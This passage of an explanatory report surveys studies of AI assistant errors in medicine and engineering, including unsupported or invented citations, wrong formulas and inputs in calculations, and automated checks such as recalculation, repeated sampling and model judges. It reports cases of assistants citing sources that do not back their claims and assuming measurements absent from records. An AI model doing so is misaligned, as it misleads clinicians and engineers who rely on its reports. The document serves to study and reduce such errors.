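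However, an assistant that can search doesn't always do so. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat ran a search on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. A user who sees that search is switched on may wrongly assume that the references came from a search.

Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, got much worse results in March 2026, with search enabled. They asked ChatGPT-5.3 how to treat open fractures, in which a wound reaches the broken bone. After it described 15 steps, they asked for three references for each step from PubMed, a database of medical articles. Of the 45 references, 11 were correct in every detail, 19 were real but had errors, and 15 could not be verified as PubMed articles. Those 15 could include real books or guidelines, so the share of invented works may be well below a third. Eight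 of the 11 correct references were to the same review article.

This was a single session, so it doesn't establish an error rate for ChatGPT-5.3. The researchers' request may have contributed to the errors, because the model had to find exactly three sources for every step of an answer it had already written, whether or not three suitable ones existed. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in 36 documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while looser prompts more often produced unsupported claims. It would probably be safer to ask for sources before the answer and let the assistant report that it found none.

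### Do real sources support the claims?

A database can confirm that a paper exists, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, an early attempt to automate this check for medical answers. The software generates medical questions, splits each model's answer into separate statements and has GPT-4 compare every statement with the sources provided. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

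The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions. The best was GPT-4 with web search, now a very old model. About 30% of its statements had no support in any source it gave, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. In one answer, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and use less energy, so checking that the source existed would not have caught the error.

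Four studies from 2026 tested newer assistants:

- Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations.
- Amani and colleagues checked the claims in their donated conversations and test responses.
- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models passages from guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with instructions to support every claim with an exact quotation.
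- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked its AI Overviews, which Gemini writes from search results.

All four relied on language models to judge support, with some human checking.

| Study | Assistants | What had to support the claim | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | GPT-4 with search | Any source in the answer | About 70% |
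| Onweller and colleagues | 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models with search | The cited page | 39–77% |
| Amani and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek with search | The citation directly after the claim | 30–46% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | At least one page cited for the statement | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models given guideline passages | The quotation alone, for every part of the claim | 13–78% |

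The tests differ in how strict they are, so the newer assistants are not necessarily worse than GPT-4. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the assistant may not have meant it to cover. Amani and colleagues found that many claims that the nearest citation did not support were supported by another citation or by a search result that the assistant had not cited. Roughly 15–20% or more of claims had no support in any of these places, and those claims were the least accurate on average.

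A long list of sources is not a sign of reliability either. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a quick check of the links would not have revealed the drop. The team suggests that models confuse facts from different pages when they have read too many. This is plausible, but longer reports may also have more sentences per citation, which the team's scoring rule would penalise.

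An answer can also be accurate on a point its cited sources don't mention, or inaccurate because it repeats a source's error. In one case that Agnoli and colleagues describe, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. Across the whole set, overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy against physicians' criteria, so checking the citations does not replace checking the advice.

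People misreport sources too. *Med-V1* (2026) describes a small language model that screened 57,000 statements in clinical guidelines against the articles they cited. Reviewers confirmed 32 cases where the article contradicted the guideline. This count is a minimum and can't be used as an error rate, because it includes only contradictions that the model flagged. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-4o both produced fewer supported claims than human experts.

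The results from Zhang and colleagues are more encouraging than the table suggests, because the models mostly stayed close to the guidelines but quoted too little of them. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, a claim might give both a dose and the date of the next blood test, while the quotation mentioned only the dose. When software searched the same guideline passages for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4.

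An engineering company could use the same approach with its own standards and procedures. A reader could then check a claim against a few lines of text instead of a whole document. The company would still have to remove superseded editions from the collection, because an exact quotation from the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 would pass all of these tests.

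## Why do assistants give wrong numbers with confidence?

A calculation can give a dangerous answer even when its arithmetic is correct. Older language models often made arithmetic mistakes. Newer ones make far fewer, and an assistant that runs code or uses a calculator hardly needs to do arithmetic itself. Most of the remaining wrong numbers come from a wrong formula, or from a wrong value in the right formula. Readers miss these errors because the arithmetic is correct.

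### The steps of a calculation

The formula for the pressure of drilling fluid, or mud, at the bottom of a well (0.052 times density times vertical depth) shows where a calculation can go wrong. For a density, or mud weight, of 12 pounds per gallon and a depth of 10,000 feet,

$$P = 0.052 \times 12 \times 10{,}000 = 6{,}240\ \text{psi}$$

To reach an answer about a well, an assistant has to choose the formula, extract the inputs from its records, convert units if necessary, do the arithmetic and interpret the result. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed.

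| Step | Example of a failure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the formula | Using 0.433 psi per foot, which holds for fresh water | 4,330 psi |
| Extracting the inputs | Using the 12,500 feet measured along a slanted hole | 7,800 psi |
| Converting units | Entering the depth in metres (3,048) as if it were feet | 1,902 psi |
| Doing the arithmetic | Swapping two digits | 6,420 psi |
| Interpreting the result | Calling the well safe when the pressure in the rock is 6,500 psi | 6,240 psi |

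An engineer would probably notice that 1,902 psi is far too low for such a deep well. The answer of 7,800 psi is 25% too high, but the arithmetic is correct and the error is much easier to miss. If the pressure in the rock is 7,000 psi, the mud is 760 psi short and oil or gas can flow into the well, while the engineer thinks there is 800 psi to spare.

A reader might accept 7,800 psi for several reasons. It is an ordinary pressure, and would be correct for a vertical well of 12,500 feet. The formula is right, and anyone who repeats the multiplication gets 7,800 again. The 12,500 also comes from the well's records, which often list measured depth next to vertical depth. To find the error, the reader has to go back to those records and ask which depth the formula needs, and someone who has just confirmed the arithmetic may see no reason to do that.

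### Grading each step

The best evidence on which steps fail comes from medicine. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,047 cases from 55 calculators that doctors often use. Each case includes a patient's notes and a value to calculate. The model has to apply an equation for 36 of the calculators and, for the other 19, add up points for criteria the patient meets, such as one point for being between 45 and 64 years old. Laboratory values, physical measurements and dose conversions count as right if they are within 5% of the reference answer, but dates and point scores must match exactly.

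GPT-4 did best of the eight models tested, none of which used tools. It got 37.9% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. The example didn't help on the 40 dose conversions, where GPT-4 scored 40% without it and 37.5% with it.

Khandekar and colleagues then had GPT-4 classify each wrong answer by the first step that failed. Without the worked example, GPT-4 used a wrong formula or rule in 35% of all cases, extracted a wrong input in 19% and made an arithmetic error in 8%. With the example, the figures were 20%, 13% and 16%. The rise in arithmetic errors could be due to the counting method, which includes only the first mistake in each answer. Once the example had supplied the right formula, arithmetic errors later in the working could be counted.

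Marking only the final answer hides mistakes in the earlier steps. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty cases from the benchmark and used a model to grade the formula, inputs, arithmetic and final answer separately. An answer passed only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy without tools fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so about three in ten of the answers that had passed under the old marking failed under the new one. Not all of these had a wrong formula or input, because the team also dropped the 5% tolerance.

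One of their cases shows how a wrong formula can pass. A 57-year-old man had so much sugar in his blood that his sodium reading needed correcting. The question specified an equation that gives

$$127 + 0.024 \times (527 - 100) = 137.2$$

A model calculated a patient's sodium level as 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It used the wrong multiplier and failed to subtract 100, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out. The benchmark accepted anything from 130.4 to 144.1, a range nearly 14 units wide, while the normal range for sodium, roughly 135 to 145, is only 10 units wide. The benchmark could therefore accept an answer that makes a patient with normal sodium look ill.

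A 5% tolerance would also be too loose for the well. It would allow an error of 312 psi, equivalent to 0.6 pounds per gallon of mud weight, and drilling crews routinely measure mud weight to the nearest 0.1 pounds per gallon.

The stricter marking is not perfect either. On 46 questions that experts also graded, the judge agreed with them about 90% of the time on the formula but only 78% on the inputs, where the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. The 43.6% is therefore approximate, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

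### Finding, comparing and counting values

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether models can find a number in a record and whether they can then use it. The MedCalc-Bench results don't separate these two skills. The paper's benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, uses hospital patients' vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Each question requires a model to look up one reading, do a short calculation, compare readings (when was the temperature highest?) or count them (how often was the heart rate too high?). The paper gives the total as 1,624 questions, but its breakdown adds up to 1,424.

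Each patient's history is given as structured data, as sentences with a fixed pattern, and in wording taken from real clinical notes. The team tested 17 models, apparently without giving them tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models, both old by December 2026.

| Task | GPT-5, structured data | GPT-5, note wording | GPT-4.1-mini, structured data | GPT-4.1-mini, note wording |
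|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic | 97.3 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 92.5 |
| Comparing | 86.7 | 72.2 | 95.3 | 83.0 |
| Counting | 78.6 | 62.2 | 82.6 | 71.6 |

GPT-5 almost always found a single reading, but it got nearly four in ten counting questions wrong when the history was written like clinical notes. A wrong count is also hard to spot, because "four episodes" looks as plausible as "five" and a doctor would have to go through the whole record to check.

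Some of these errors may be faults in the benchmark. With structured data, GPT-4.1-mini and the much smaller Qwen3 8B, in its reasoning mode, got exactly the same scores for finding the highest reading (89.58%) and the lowest (92.71%), which would be a strange coincidence if each model were making its own mistakes. Ties could explain the matching scores. If a patient's temperature reached the same peak twice, either time is a fair answer, but the benchmark accepts only one.

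The conversion to note wording also introduced errors, which the team found in 4 of the 100 samples it checked. If each sample was a single set of readings, only 44% of patients with 20 sets would have an error-free history, and one altered value can change a count. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop in counting accuracy mainly to abbreviations and missing units, such as "BP 120/70" for "blood pressure 120/70 mmHg". With only those two changes, the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell by 13 points, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell by only 3. Other wording changes or conversion errors must account for most of GPT-4.1-mini's drop.

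Extra training on medical text often made models worse with numbers. On structured data, MediPhi got 22% of the arithmetic questions right, while Phi-3.5-mini, the model it was based on, got 76%. The comparison may be unfair, because the team seems to have run the base model in a reasoning mode but not MediPhi. MedGemma 4B got 1.6% of the comparison questions right, while its base model got 63.5%. MedGemma may have scored so low because it had trouble giving answers in the required form, but it was also eight points worse than its base model at arithmetic.

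The two exceptions were UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1. Their developers had trained them on written-out reasoning, and both beat their base model, Llama 3.1 8B, at comparing and counting. All the models tested are small, so the results may not apply to the large medical products that hospitals buy. They are still a good reason to test a medical model on numbers separately, since a higher score on medical knowledge could hide a loss of numerical skill.

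Results from radiology are much better. Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, gave four models six tasks with 300 reports each, apparently without tools. Some tasks required extracting a measurement, such as the size of the largest lung nodule, and others required applying a rule, such as deciding from a bone scan whether a patient had osteoporosis. GPT-5-mini was at least 99% accurate on every task. Neither it nor o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, made any apparent mathematical errors.

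Most of the remaining mistakes by these two models involved medical terms and the conventions of radiology reports. A model might give the width of a different bile duct from the one in the question, or mistake an image number for a measurement, reading "series 4, image 52" as a width of 4 mm. In both cases the number is in the report but refers to something else, which is the same kind of mistake as using measured depth for vertical depth.

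The absence of mathematical errors is less surprising given that the prompts stated the rule to apply and the tasks needed only a comparison or a simple sum. The models didn't have to recall a formula, which was GPT-4's biggest problem in MedCalc-Bench. GPT-5-mini also made only about nine mistakes in 1,800 answers, and the reviewers disregarded faulty reasoning if the final answer was right. Nowroozi and colleagues list scores with many variables and growth across several reports as harder tasks for future work. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026), a report from a radiology informatics conference in June, Nowroozi cautioned that even the best models could still hallucinate.

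### What calculators and code fix

Wang and colleagues tried to fix bad arithmetic by having models write a short program for each calculation, which a computer then ran. They also tried retrieval, which gives the model the right formula from a library. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B made each of the main kinds of error in 940 cases. One answer can contain several kinds.

| Kind of error | Neither | Code only | Formulas only | Both |
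|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Missing input | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Misjudged clinical meaning | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |
| Wrong value from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Wrong unit | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |

Code alone removed 79% of the arithmetic errors but almost none of the formula errors, because the model still wrote the formula. With both remedies, arithmetic errors fell by 83%, but wrong values from the notes fell by only 21%.

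Supplying the formula also improved overall accuracy more than code did. In a separate comparison, a model scored 25.6% with code alone, 53.1% with formulas alone and 64.7% with both. The paper doesn't name the model, but the last figure matches its results for GPT-4o-mini, which scored about 31% with neither. Code alone apparently didn't improve the score, and may have lowered it.

Point scores were harder to fix than equations. With both remedies, GPT-4o-mini got 73% of the equations right but only 50% of the point scores. Software can add up the points, but deciding whether the patient meets each criterion still takes judgment. One liver score, for example, depends on how much fluid has collected in the abdomen. If a model treats "trace" fluid as none, the total will be wrong even if the addition is correct.

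A purpose-built calculator helps more than general code because its makers have already written and tested the formula, so the model only has to pick the calculator and fill in the values. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, by the team behind OpenMedCalc, a free set of such calculators, reports that accuracy on 48 kinds of calculation rose from 33% to over 95%. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, gives the results by model. Wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for GPT and from 88% to 16% for Llama, and the calculators worked better than retrieval or code alone. The models tested were versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both now old.

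Llama still made more than three times as many errors as GPT with the same calculators, so most of the difference must come from choosing a calculator and filling it in. If an engineer's assistant enters the measured depth of 12,500 feet instead of the vertical depth, even a perfect calculator will return the wrong pressure, 7,800 psi. Labeling the box "vertical depth, not measured depth" would help, but the assistant would still have to find the right figure.

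The calculator itself can also be wrong. *AgentMD* describes a system that used a language model to build 2,164 medical calculators from published papers. Just over 85% passed a quality check, so around 300 could be faulty. A faulty calculator is worse than an occasional slip because it can repeat the same error for every patient.

Newer models with tools do far better on MedCalc-Bench than GPT-4 did. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 running Python code on a corrected version of the benchmark. The paper's own system, which used GPT-5.5 to write the calculators and Qwen3 8B, with extra training, to extract the inputs, scored 86.7%. If the test had 1,100 questions, the size *Medmarks* (2026) gives for the benchmark, the two systems differed by about five answers. With good calculators and suitable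 training, a small model can apparently do about as well as a much larger one.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, an audit from March 2026, argues that the benchmark mainly tests recall of formulas and decimal arithmetic. When the Chinese model GLM-4.7 had the formulas in its prompt and could run code, its score rose from 36% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases. Some of the remaining misses reflect wrong reference answers. But the benchmark also gives the model the patient's notes and tells it which value to calculate, and a doctor's question often does neither, so accuracy in a clinic may differ from 85.5%.

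Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedMCP-Calc*, tested what happens without that help. Their 118 tasks describe a clinical problem in everyday language, such as judging the risk to a patient with chest pain, without naming a calculator. The model has to decide which calculators the problem needs and get the patient's data from a database. It can also search the web and run Python. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 23 models in January 2026:

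| Share the model got right (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators chosen | 67 | 60 | 54 |
| Patient data found | 71 | 53 | 55 |
| Results calculated | 34 | 27 | 26 |

These scores may be somewhat harsh. GPT-5 drafted the sequence of calculators for each task and people reviewed it, but two doctors could reasonably choose different calculators for the same patient. The study did not compare the models with clinicians. But the models also missed much of the patient data, and a calculation with a missing input is unlikely to be right. All three models have successors, which probably do better.

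Models often did not use their tools. Claude Opus 4.5 ran Python about four times per task, while GPT-5 ran it once in every 17 tasks. Claude looked up almost nothing on the web, so it relied on formulas from memory. As with search, a user who knows that an assistant has a calculator may wrongly assume that it used it.

Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model to use every tool heavily. It ran Python about eight times per task and found slightly more of the patient data than Claude, but calculated only 20% of the results correctly. That was still over three times the score of a similar model without the training. Using tools more often helps, but the model still has to choose the right calculation.

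### Does stated confidence reveal the errors?

Nothing about 7,800 psi marks it as doubtful. The model that got the sodium formula wrong answered 135.432, although the sodium reading was a whole number. Multiplication produces extra digits whether or not the inputs are right, and those digits make a number look more carefully measured than it is.

Models can also supply an input that the record doesn't contain. One of the radiology tasks was to find areas of unusually high activity on a PET scan, using a measurement called SUVmax. In 75 of 300 cases, Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of the four models without reasoning training, assumed SUVmax values that were not in the report. A reader who saw only the conclusion could not tell that the model had assumed the measurement behind it.

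An assistant that stated how sure it was could help readers decide what to check. Khandekar, Wang, Nguyen, Nowroozi and their colleagues reported how often answers were right, but not how sure the models were. The closest evidence comes from Yona and colleagues, who found that on factual questions a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time.

It is possible to estimate what that would mean for calculations. Suppose an assistant gets 86% of them right, and the user rechecks the fifth of the answers with the lowest confidence. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the user will find

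- 41% of the errors if the figure is 70%,
- 63% of the errors if it is 85%.

Rechecking a random fifth of the answers would find only 20% of the errors, so confidence helps users decide which answers to recheck first. But between 6% and 10% of the answers they didn't recheck would still be wrong, which is far too many for drug doses or well pressures.

A model's confidence may be a less reliable guide to accuracy for calculations than for facts. Confidence is sometimes low for an obscure fact because the training text contained little about it. When the model takes the wrong depth from a table, there may be little to lower its confidence, because the formula is familiar and the number appears in the document. It could give the same 7,800 psi every time. Even a well-calibrated "95% sure" would not show the engineer whether the doubt concerned the formula, the inputs or the arithmetic.

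A list of the inputs, with the unit and source of each, would be more useful than a percentage. An engineer who reads "depth: 12,500 feet, from the measured-depth column" can see what went wrong without repeating the calculation.

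## Which errors can automated checks catch?

Software can check an answer more easily when the assistant lists its inputs with their units and sources. An automated check compares an answer with something else, such as a physical rule, a document or a second answer, and it can catch an error only if the two conflict. Automated checks are good at catching impossible numbers and many invented statements, but much worse at catching omissions and wrong assumptions.

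### Fixed rules

The simplest checks are rules that an engineer writes once and ordinary software applies every time. A unit check confirms that the units in a formula combine to give the right units for the result. A range check rejects values outside set limits.

The drilling errors from the previous section show how much these rules catch. The correct mud pressure was 6,240 psi at a vertical depth of 10,000 feet. Suppose a range rule accepts anything from 0.4 to 1.0 psi per foot of vertical depth, which is 4,000 to 10,000 psi for this well, and a second rule recalculates the pressure from the well's recorded mud weight and vertical depth.

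| Error | Answer | Unit check | Range check | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for fresh water | 4,330 psi | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Depth measured along the hole | 7,800 psi | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Metres entered as feet | 1,902 psi | Caught if the depth carries its unit | Caught | Caught |
| Two digits swapped | 6,420 psi | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Well called safe when the rock pressure is 6,500 psi | 6,240 psi | Passes | Passes | Passes |

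The range check catches only the error that an engineer would probably have noticed anyway. Recalculation works far better, but only if the software takes the vertical depth from the records instead of reusing the assistant's figure. The software can catch the last error only if somebody has thought to add a rule that the mud pressure must exceed the rock pressure.

A mass balance check tests whether the mass flowing into a vessel equals the mass flowing out, as it must when a plant is running steadily. If 100 tonnes an hour enter a separator and a draft report has 30 leaving as gas and 60 as liquid, the check catches the error because 10 tonnes an hour are missing. If the true figures are 30 for gas and 70 for liquid and the assistant swaps them, the check misses the error because the total is still 100. The check can also reject a correct report during start-up, when less leaves the vessel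 than enters because it is filling.

### Testing an explanation against the plant

Software can check explanations as well as numbers against physical rules. Galitsky and Rybalov (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control*, describe a framework for checking explanations of plant faults, such as a restricted pump or a sticking valve. A language model proposes a cause, and logic software tests whether the cause would account for the fault, whether the explanation lacks a necessary premise, and whether it conflicts with physical constraints or sensor data. The software also generates rival explanations and tests whether any defeats the first. It weighs the rivals using operators' notes and alarm logs, separating the main statements from supporting remarks.

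Suppose the flow of cooling water falls and an assistant blames a blockage at the pump's inlet. A blocked inlet would also lower the pressure at the pump's outlet, so the explanation fails if the plant's records show that this pressure rose. A valve stuck partly shut downstream would fit the records better, because it would lower the flow and raise the pressure. A reader who didn't look up the pressure might still accept the assistant's explanation because it sounds reasonable.

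Galitsky and Rybalov tested the framework on 500 scenarios. Their abstract reports that it "substantially" reduced false explanations, particularly where an attractive explanation contradicted the plant's records, but gives no error rates and doesn't name the model. They also compiled the scenarios themselves, so the framework may suit those faults better than the ones in a real plant. Its verdicts also depend on the rules and the sensors. If nobody has described how a leaking bypass valve behaves, the software can't suggest one as an alternative explanation, and a faulty pressure gauge could make it reject the right explanation.

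### Comparing an answer with documents

Most of what an assistant writes is too varied to check with fixed rules, but software can compare each claim with retrieved text, much as SourceCheckup compares medical answers with their cited sources.

Joseph (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a self-verifying system on engineering design work, such as documenting computer models of parts and checking designs against standards. The system retrieves documents and drafts an answer from them. It then turns each claim in the draft into a question, answers that question from the documents and scores its own confidence. If the score is low, it retrieves more documents and tries again. It flags for the user any claim it can't verify.

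On a 100-point measure of factual consistency, the combined system scored 71.4. Retrieval without the checking step scored 60.8, and a model that checked its own claims from memory scored 55.9. Joseph reports a 28% improvement over both, but the improvement over retrieval alone is 17%. Five experienced mechanical engineers reviewed 100 answers and rated the combined system 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.8 for self-checking. The paper reports no such rating for retrieval alone, so the engineers' ratings don't show how much the checking step adds.

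The models were Mistral 7B and a version of LLaMA 2, both already old when Joseph presented the work in August 2025. Current models would probably score higher, but even a better model that checks itself from memory relies on the same memory that produced the error.

Joseph traced 12% of the remaining errors to ambiguous questions, 8% to outdated standards and 6% to misread design data, which leaves about three quarters unexplained. Software that compares claims with their sources misses errors from outdated standards, because a claim taken from a superseded edition still matches its source.

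Automated checks detect some kinds of invention more easily than others. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, combined formal rules with a comparison of meaning to check reports on damaged medical devices. They report that the system detected over 83% of invented structured entries but only 72% of inventions that required a judgement about meaning. This gap is to be expected, because a serial number can simply be looked up in the file, while a sentence about why a casing cracked may paraphrase the file fairly or subtly distort it. Writers also finished their reports 30% faster. A buyer would still need the false rejection rate, because a checker that flagged every sentence would detect 100% of the inventions.

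Measured results from working industrial systems are scarce. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026), from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes three projects, including a move from online models to one that runs offline. It is meant to show how to build known safeguards into industrial systems, so it is more useful for designing a system than for estimating its error rate.

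Checking each claim against a source can't reveal omissions, because the software only looks up claims that are present. Software can find some omissions by also checking the source against the text. For a clinical note, it can take each statement in the consultation transcript and look for it in the note. That would catch an allergy that the patient mentioned and the note left out, but not an allergy that nobody mentioned.

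### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Repeated sampling makes use of this. The user or the software asks several times and treats disagreement as a warning. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs give it is

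$$p^{\,n}$$

For five runs, this is about 0.2% if *p* is 30%, but 50% if *p* is 87%. Repetition is good at catching errors that vary between runs, but it catches hardly any that the model makes nearly every time. In Naser's tests, repetition filtered out many invented citations.

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, show how stable other errors can be. At Duke University, they put 46 introductory physics questions to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer models had replaced by December 2026. They asked each question 100 times, each time in a new conversation and apparently without giving the model tools.

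| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Questions right in all 100 runs | 11 | 11 |
| Questions never right | 3 | 2 |
| Share of all runs that were right | 76.25% | 57.12% |

On two of the mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in all 100 runs. On one of the electricity and magnetism questions, it chose the same wrong option in 87 runs and never chose the right one. Anyone who asked that question five times would get five identical wrong answers about half the time.

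Suppose a user accepts an answer only when at least 95 of the 100 runs agree. In mechanics, the user would accept 14 right answers (the 11 in the table and three that were right in 98 runs) and at least two wrong ones, so at least one in eight accepted answers would be wrong. That is better than the original error rate of nearly one in four, but it is a small improvement for the effort of asking every question 100 times.

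The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.1 does physics in general, because the questions were screenshots and the model could reply only with a single letter, without written working. It may have repeated some errors because it misread a diagram the same way each time. The cause hardly matters to someone who checks answers by repeating the question, though, because the wrong answers were as consistent as the right ones.

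Consistent answers can also share an unstated assumption. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues asked an assistant based on GPT-4o, without live retrieval, for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. They worded the question three ways and got 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. These values are reasonable at room temperature, but at 2,000°F the stiffness is 125.5 gigapascals. None of the answers mentioned temperature, so an engineer working on a very hot component could have trusted their agreement and used a value about 65% too high.

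The repetition was a weak test because the researchers asked all three questions in one conversation, so the first answer may have influenced the others. But when they asked what mattered most in determining the stiffness, the assistant named temperature, the condition missing from its earlier answers. Asking what an answer depends on may therefore reveal more than repeating the original question.

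When software compares the answers to a calculation, it should extract the numbers and compare those, not the wording. Lybeck and colleagues used a common measure of similarity in wording, which rated the answers giving 211 and 208 as 95% similar. It rated those giving 207 and 208 as about 65% similar, even though the numbers were closer, because the answer with 207 included an extra sentence of advice.

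### Agreement between models

Comparing answers from two models can catch an error if the second model doesn't repeat it. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of a dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, so comparing any two would have shown that at least one was wrong. The more often the models make the same mistake, the fewer errors this check catches.

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and software flags every question on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, so at most 1% of answers are wrong but unflagged. The software flags at least 18% of questions. Now suppose the models share half their errors, giving the same wrong answers to the same questions. Then 5% of answers are wrong but unflagged, and the software flags only 10% of questions. Shared errors make the check look better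 because it flags fewer questions, even though it misses at least five times as many errors.

Models are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same public text. A mistake that is common in textbooks or on websites can end up in all of them, and a fact missing from that text may be missing from all of them. An organisation can measure the overlap by giving two models questions with known answers from its own work and counting how often both give the same wrong answer. Without that count, agreement between the models is hard to interpret.

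### Model judges

A model judge can assess qualities that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a summary is clear, and it costs far less than an expert's time. Two reviews published in 2026 examined how well such judges do in healthcare. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, covered 49 studies and found that agreement with experts depended on the task:

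| Task | Agreement between judges and experts |
|---|---|
| Structured, such as checking clinical documentation | 0.82–0.93 |
| Semi-structured | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

The studies used different measures of agreement, so 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the verdicts matched. The scores for complex reasoning are low partly because experts disagree about the right answer, which limits how closely a judge can match them. In one of the studies, a panel of models scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians, while the clinicians scored 0.43 for agreement with one another.

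Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and similarly concluded that agreement is often "moderate to strong" but varies widely between tasks. The two reviews are only partly independent because they cover the same field over nearly the same years. They also describe known biases, in which a judge may prefer the first of two answers, a longer answer, or one from a related model. Testers can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, limiting their length and hiding which model wrote each one.

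Errors are harder to catch when the judge and the model it is judging share a gap in knowledge. If a model has not learned that two drugs interact, it may recommend them together without a warning. A judge with the same gap will pass the recommendation, and may do so consistently and with a sensible explanation. Li, Akhtar and colleagues argue that this risk is widespread, because 27 of the 49 studies used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and 36 did not test for bias. None tested whether the judge could distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones.

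The review's argument is convincing enough to act on, although the review doesn't measure how often shared gaps cause false acceptances. The review recommends using a judge from a different family of models, and counts GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the same family. For uses that could affect patients, it recommends a panel of models from several families, adding models until another one no longer reduces the overlap in errors. This should help, although models from different developers can still share gaps.

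Disagreement within a panel can be hard to interpret too. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges score a model that coaches dental hygiene students. One judge flagged hallucinations that no other judge confirmed. Because no dental expert had graded the answers, there was no way to tell whether these were false alarms or real errors that the other judges had missed. The team advises using ordinary code for any check that has a known answer and judges only for the rest.

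AI judges are especially bad at noticing omissions, which accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests of medical advice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini could judge, apparently without search, whether answers to medical questions were complete. In one set of 540 answers, clinicians had marked what was missing and how much harm it could do. On that set, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.56 at separating complete answers from incomplete ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

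They did slightly better, at 0.50 to 0.66, on 1,281 answers from HealthBench. But GPT-4.1 had labeled which of those answers were complete, using criteria written by clinicians, so the comparison was partly between one model and another.

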